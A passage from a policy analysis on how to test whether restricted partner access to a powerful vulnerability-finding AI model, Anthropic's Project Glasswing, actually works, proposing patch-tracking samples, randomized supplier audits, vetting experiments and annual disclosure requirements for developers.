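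The low number of known attacks is more encouraging but hard to interpret. VulnCheck linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and identified only two that attackers had exploited. This could mean that the patches came in time, that attackers had easier targets, or that other attacks have gone unnoticed.

A better test would follow a random sample of the flaws that partners and Anthropic have found. Each month, an independent group would record how many of the flaws had a patch and how many affected machines had installed each patch. Whenever a new open-weight model came out, the group would run it on the original code to see which flaws it found without help.

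Suppose the sample contains 500 serious flaws and a new open model finds 200 of them. If users have installed patches for 190 of those 200, the head start has largely worked. If they have patched only 60, attackers can find the other 140 with a free tool, and the head start was too short. The total number of patches would not be enough to judge whether the head start worked, because maintainers may have fixed mostly flaws that the open model can't find.

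Such a test should begin soon. In June, Anthropic warned that rival companies could release comparable models within six to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), perhaps without safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. A comparable model with safeguards, GPT-5.5, had already been on sale since April.

### Separating the effect of audits from that of vetting

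Even if all five tests went well, they would not show whether vetting was the reason. The partners might be safe because developers chose them well, because their suppliers were secure, or because nobody had tried to attack them. Simply comparing audited partners with the rest would not answer this either, because careful partners would be the first to volunteer for audits.

A developer could avoid this problem by introducing supplier audits in random order. For example, if it had 200 partners who had all passed the same vetting, it could pick 50 at random each quarter and audit their suppliers, covering everyone within a year. Until the last round, it could compare partners whose suppliers had been audited with those still waiting. If authorised break-ins succeeded much less often in the audited group, the audits would be adding protection beyond what vetting provided. If the two groups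 did equally well, the audits might not be worth their cost.

Partners waiting for an audit would lose little, since no developer could audit everyone at once. The most widely shared suppliers are an exception, and the developer should audit them immediately and leave them out of the draw.

Shared suppliers also make the comparison less clear, because when the developer audits a supplier for one partner, every other partner that uses that supplier benefits too. The developer can group partners that share suppliers and randomize groups rather than individual partners, but this leaves fewer independent comparisons.

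The experiment could measure the effect of audits on common weaknesses but not on rare disasters. If audits cut the success rate of authorised break-in attempts from 20 to 10 percent, the developer would need about 200 attempts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. With 100 partners in each group, that is two attempts per partner over the year. If the developer waited for real compromises instead, and audits cut the yearly rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, it would need about 4,700 partner-years in each group, which would take 47 years with the same number of partners.

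Developers would therefore have to judge audits by the weaknesses they remove. This is reasonable for ordinary failures such as forgotten keys, but less reliable for a patient state attacker, who may use a method that neither the auditors nor the break-in specialists considered.

To measure what vetting adds, a developer would also need to vary it. Mythos 5 is too dangerous for such an experiment, but with a less dangerous model, a developer could randomly assign applicants to a light or thorough check, then compare how often each group broke the rules. The Pentagon could test audits in a similar way. If it restarts outside certification in a narrower form, it could choose at random which of several similar contracts require it first.

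### What developers would have to publish

Outsiders could judge most of these tests without knowing any partner's name. They would need the developer to publish the following at least once a year:

- the number of organisations and people with access each month, including contractors and suppliers
- the number of applications, approvals and refusals at each tier, by size and sector
- every lost key, shared account, unexplained log-in and action outside the permitted bounds, with how long it lasted and who noticed it
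- the number of accounts suspended, and how many turned out to belong to honest users
- the number of suppliers that large groups of partners share
- the flaws confirmed, reported, patched and installed, with duplicates and withdrawn reports counted separately
- the design of each test before it begins, including the result that would count as a failure, and all the results afterwards

The last item stops a developer from running ten tests and publishing the best three, or from deciding after a bad result that the test was unfair. An outside body should hold the full records and confirm the totals, because a developer that hopes to sell access has reason to choose narrow definitions. Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without giving the details needed to check them.

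Some details should stay secret for a time. A supplier that has just failed a break-in exercise needs to fix the fault before anyone describes it, and a list naming shared suppliers would help attackers. Publishing only totals, a few months late, would avoid most of this risk.

Developers also need a reason to keep publishing when the results are bad. De Mooy suggests that if the government repeatedly fails to report on its reviews of AI models, its framework should expire unless lawmakers renew it. A developer could similarly promise to admit no new partners while a report is overdue.

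Contracts with partners may have to change first. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic wrote confidentiality into its agreements at partners' request when Glasswing began. It later loosened those terms so that partners could share their findings about software flaws with outsiders, including the press. Partners would have to agree to be as open about their own lost keys and failed tests, which are more embarrassing to report.
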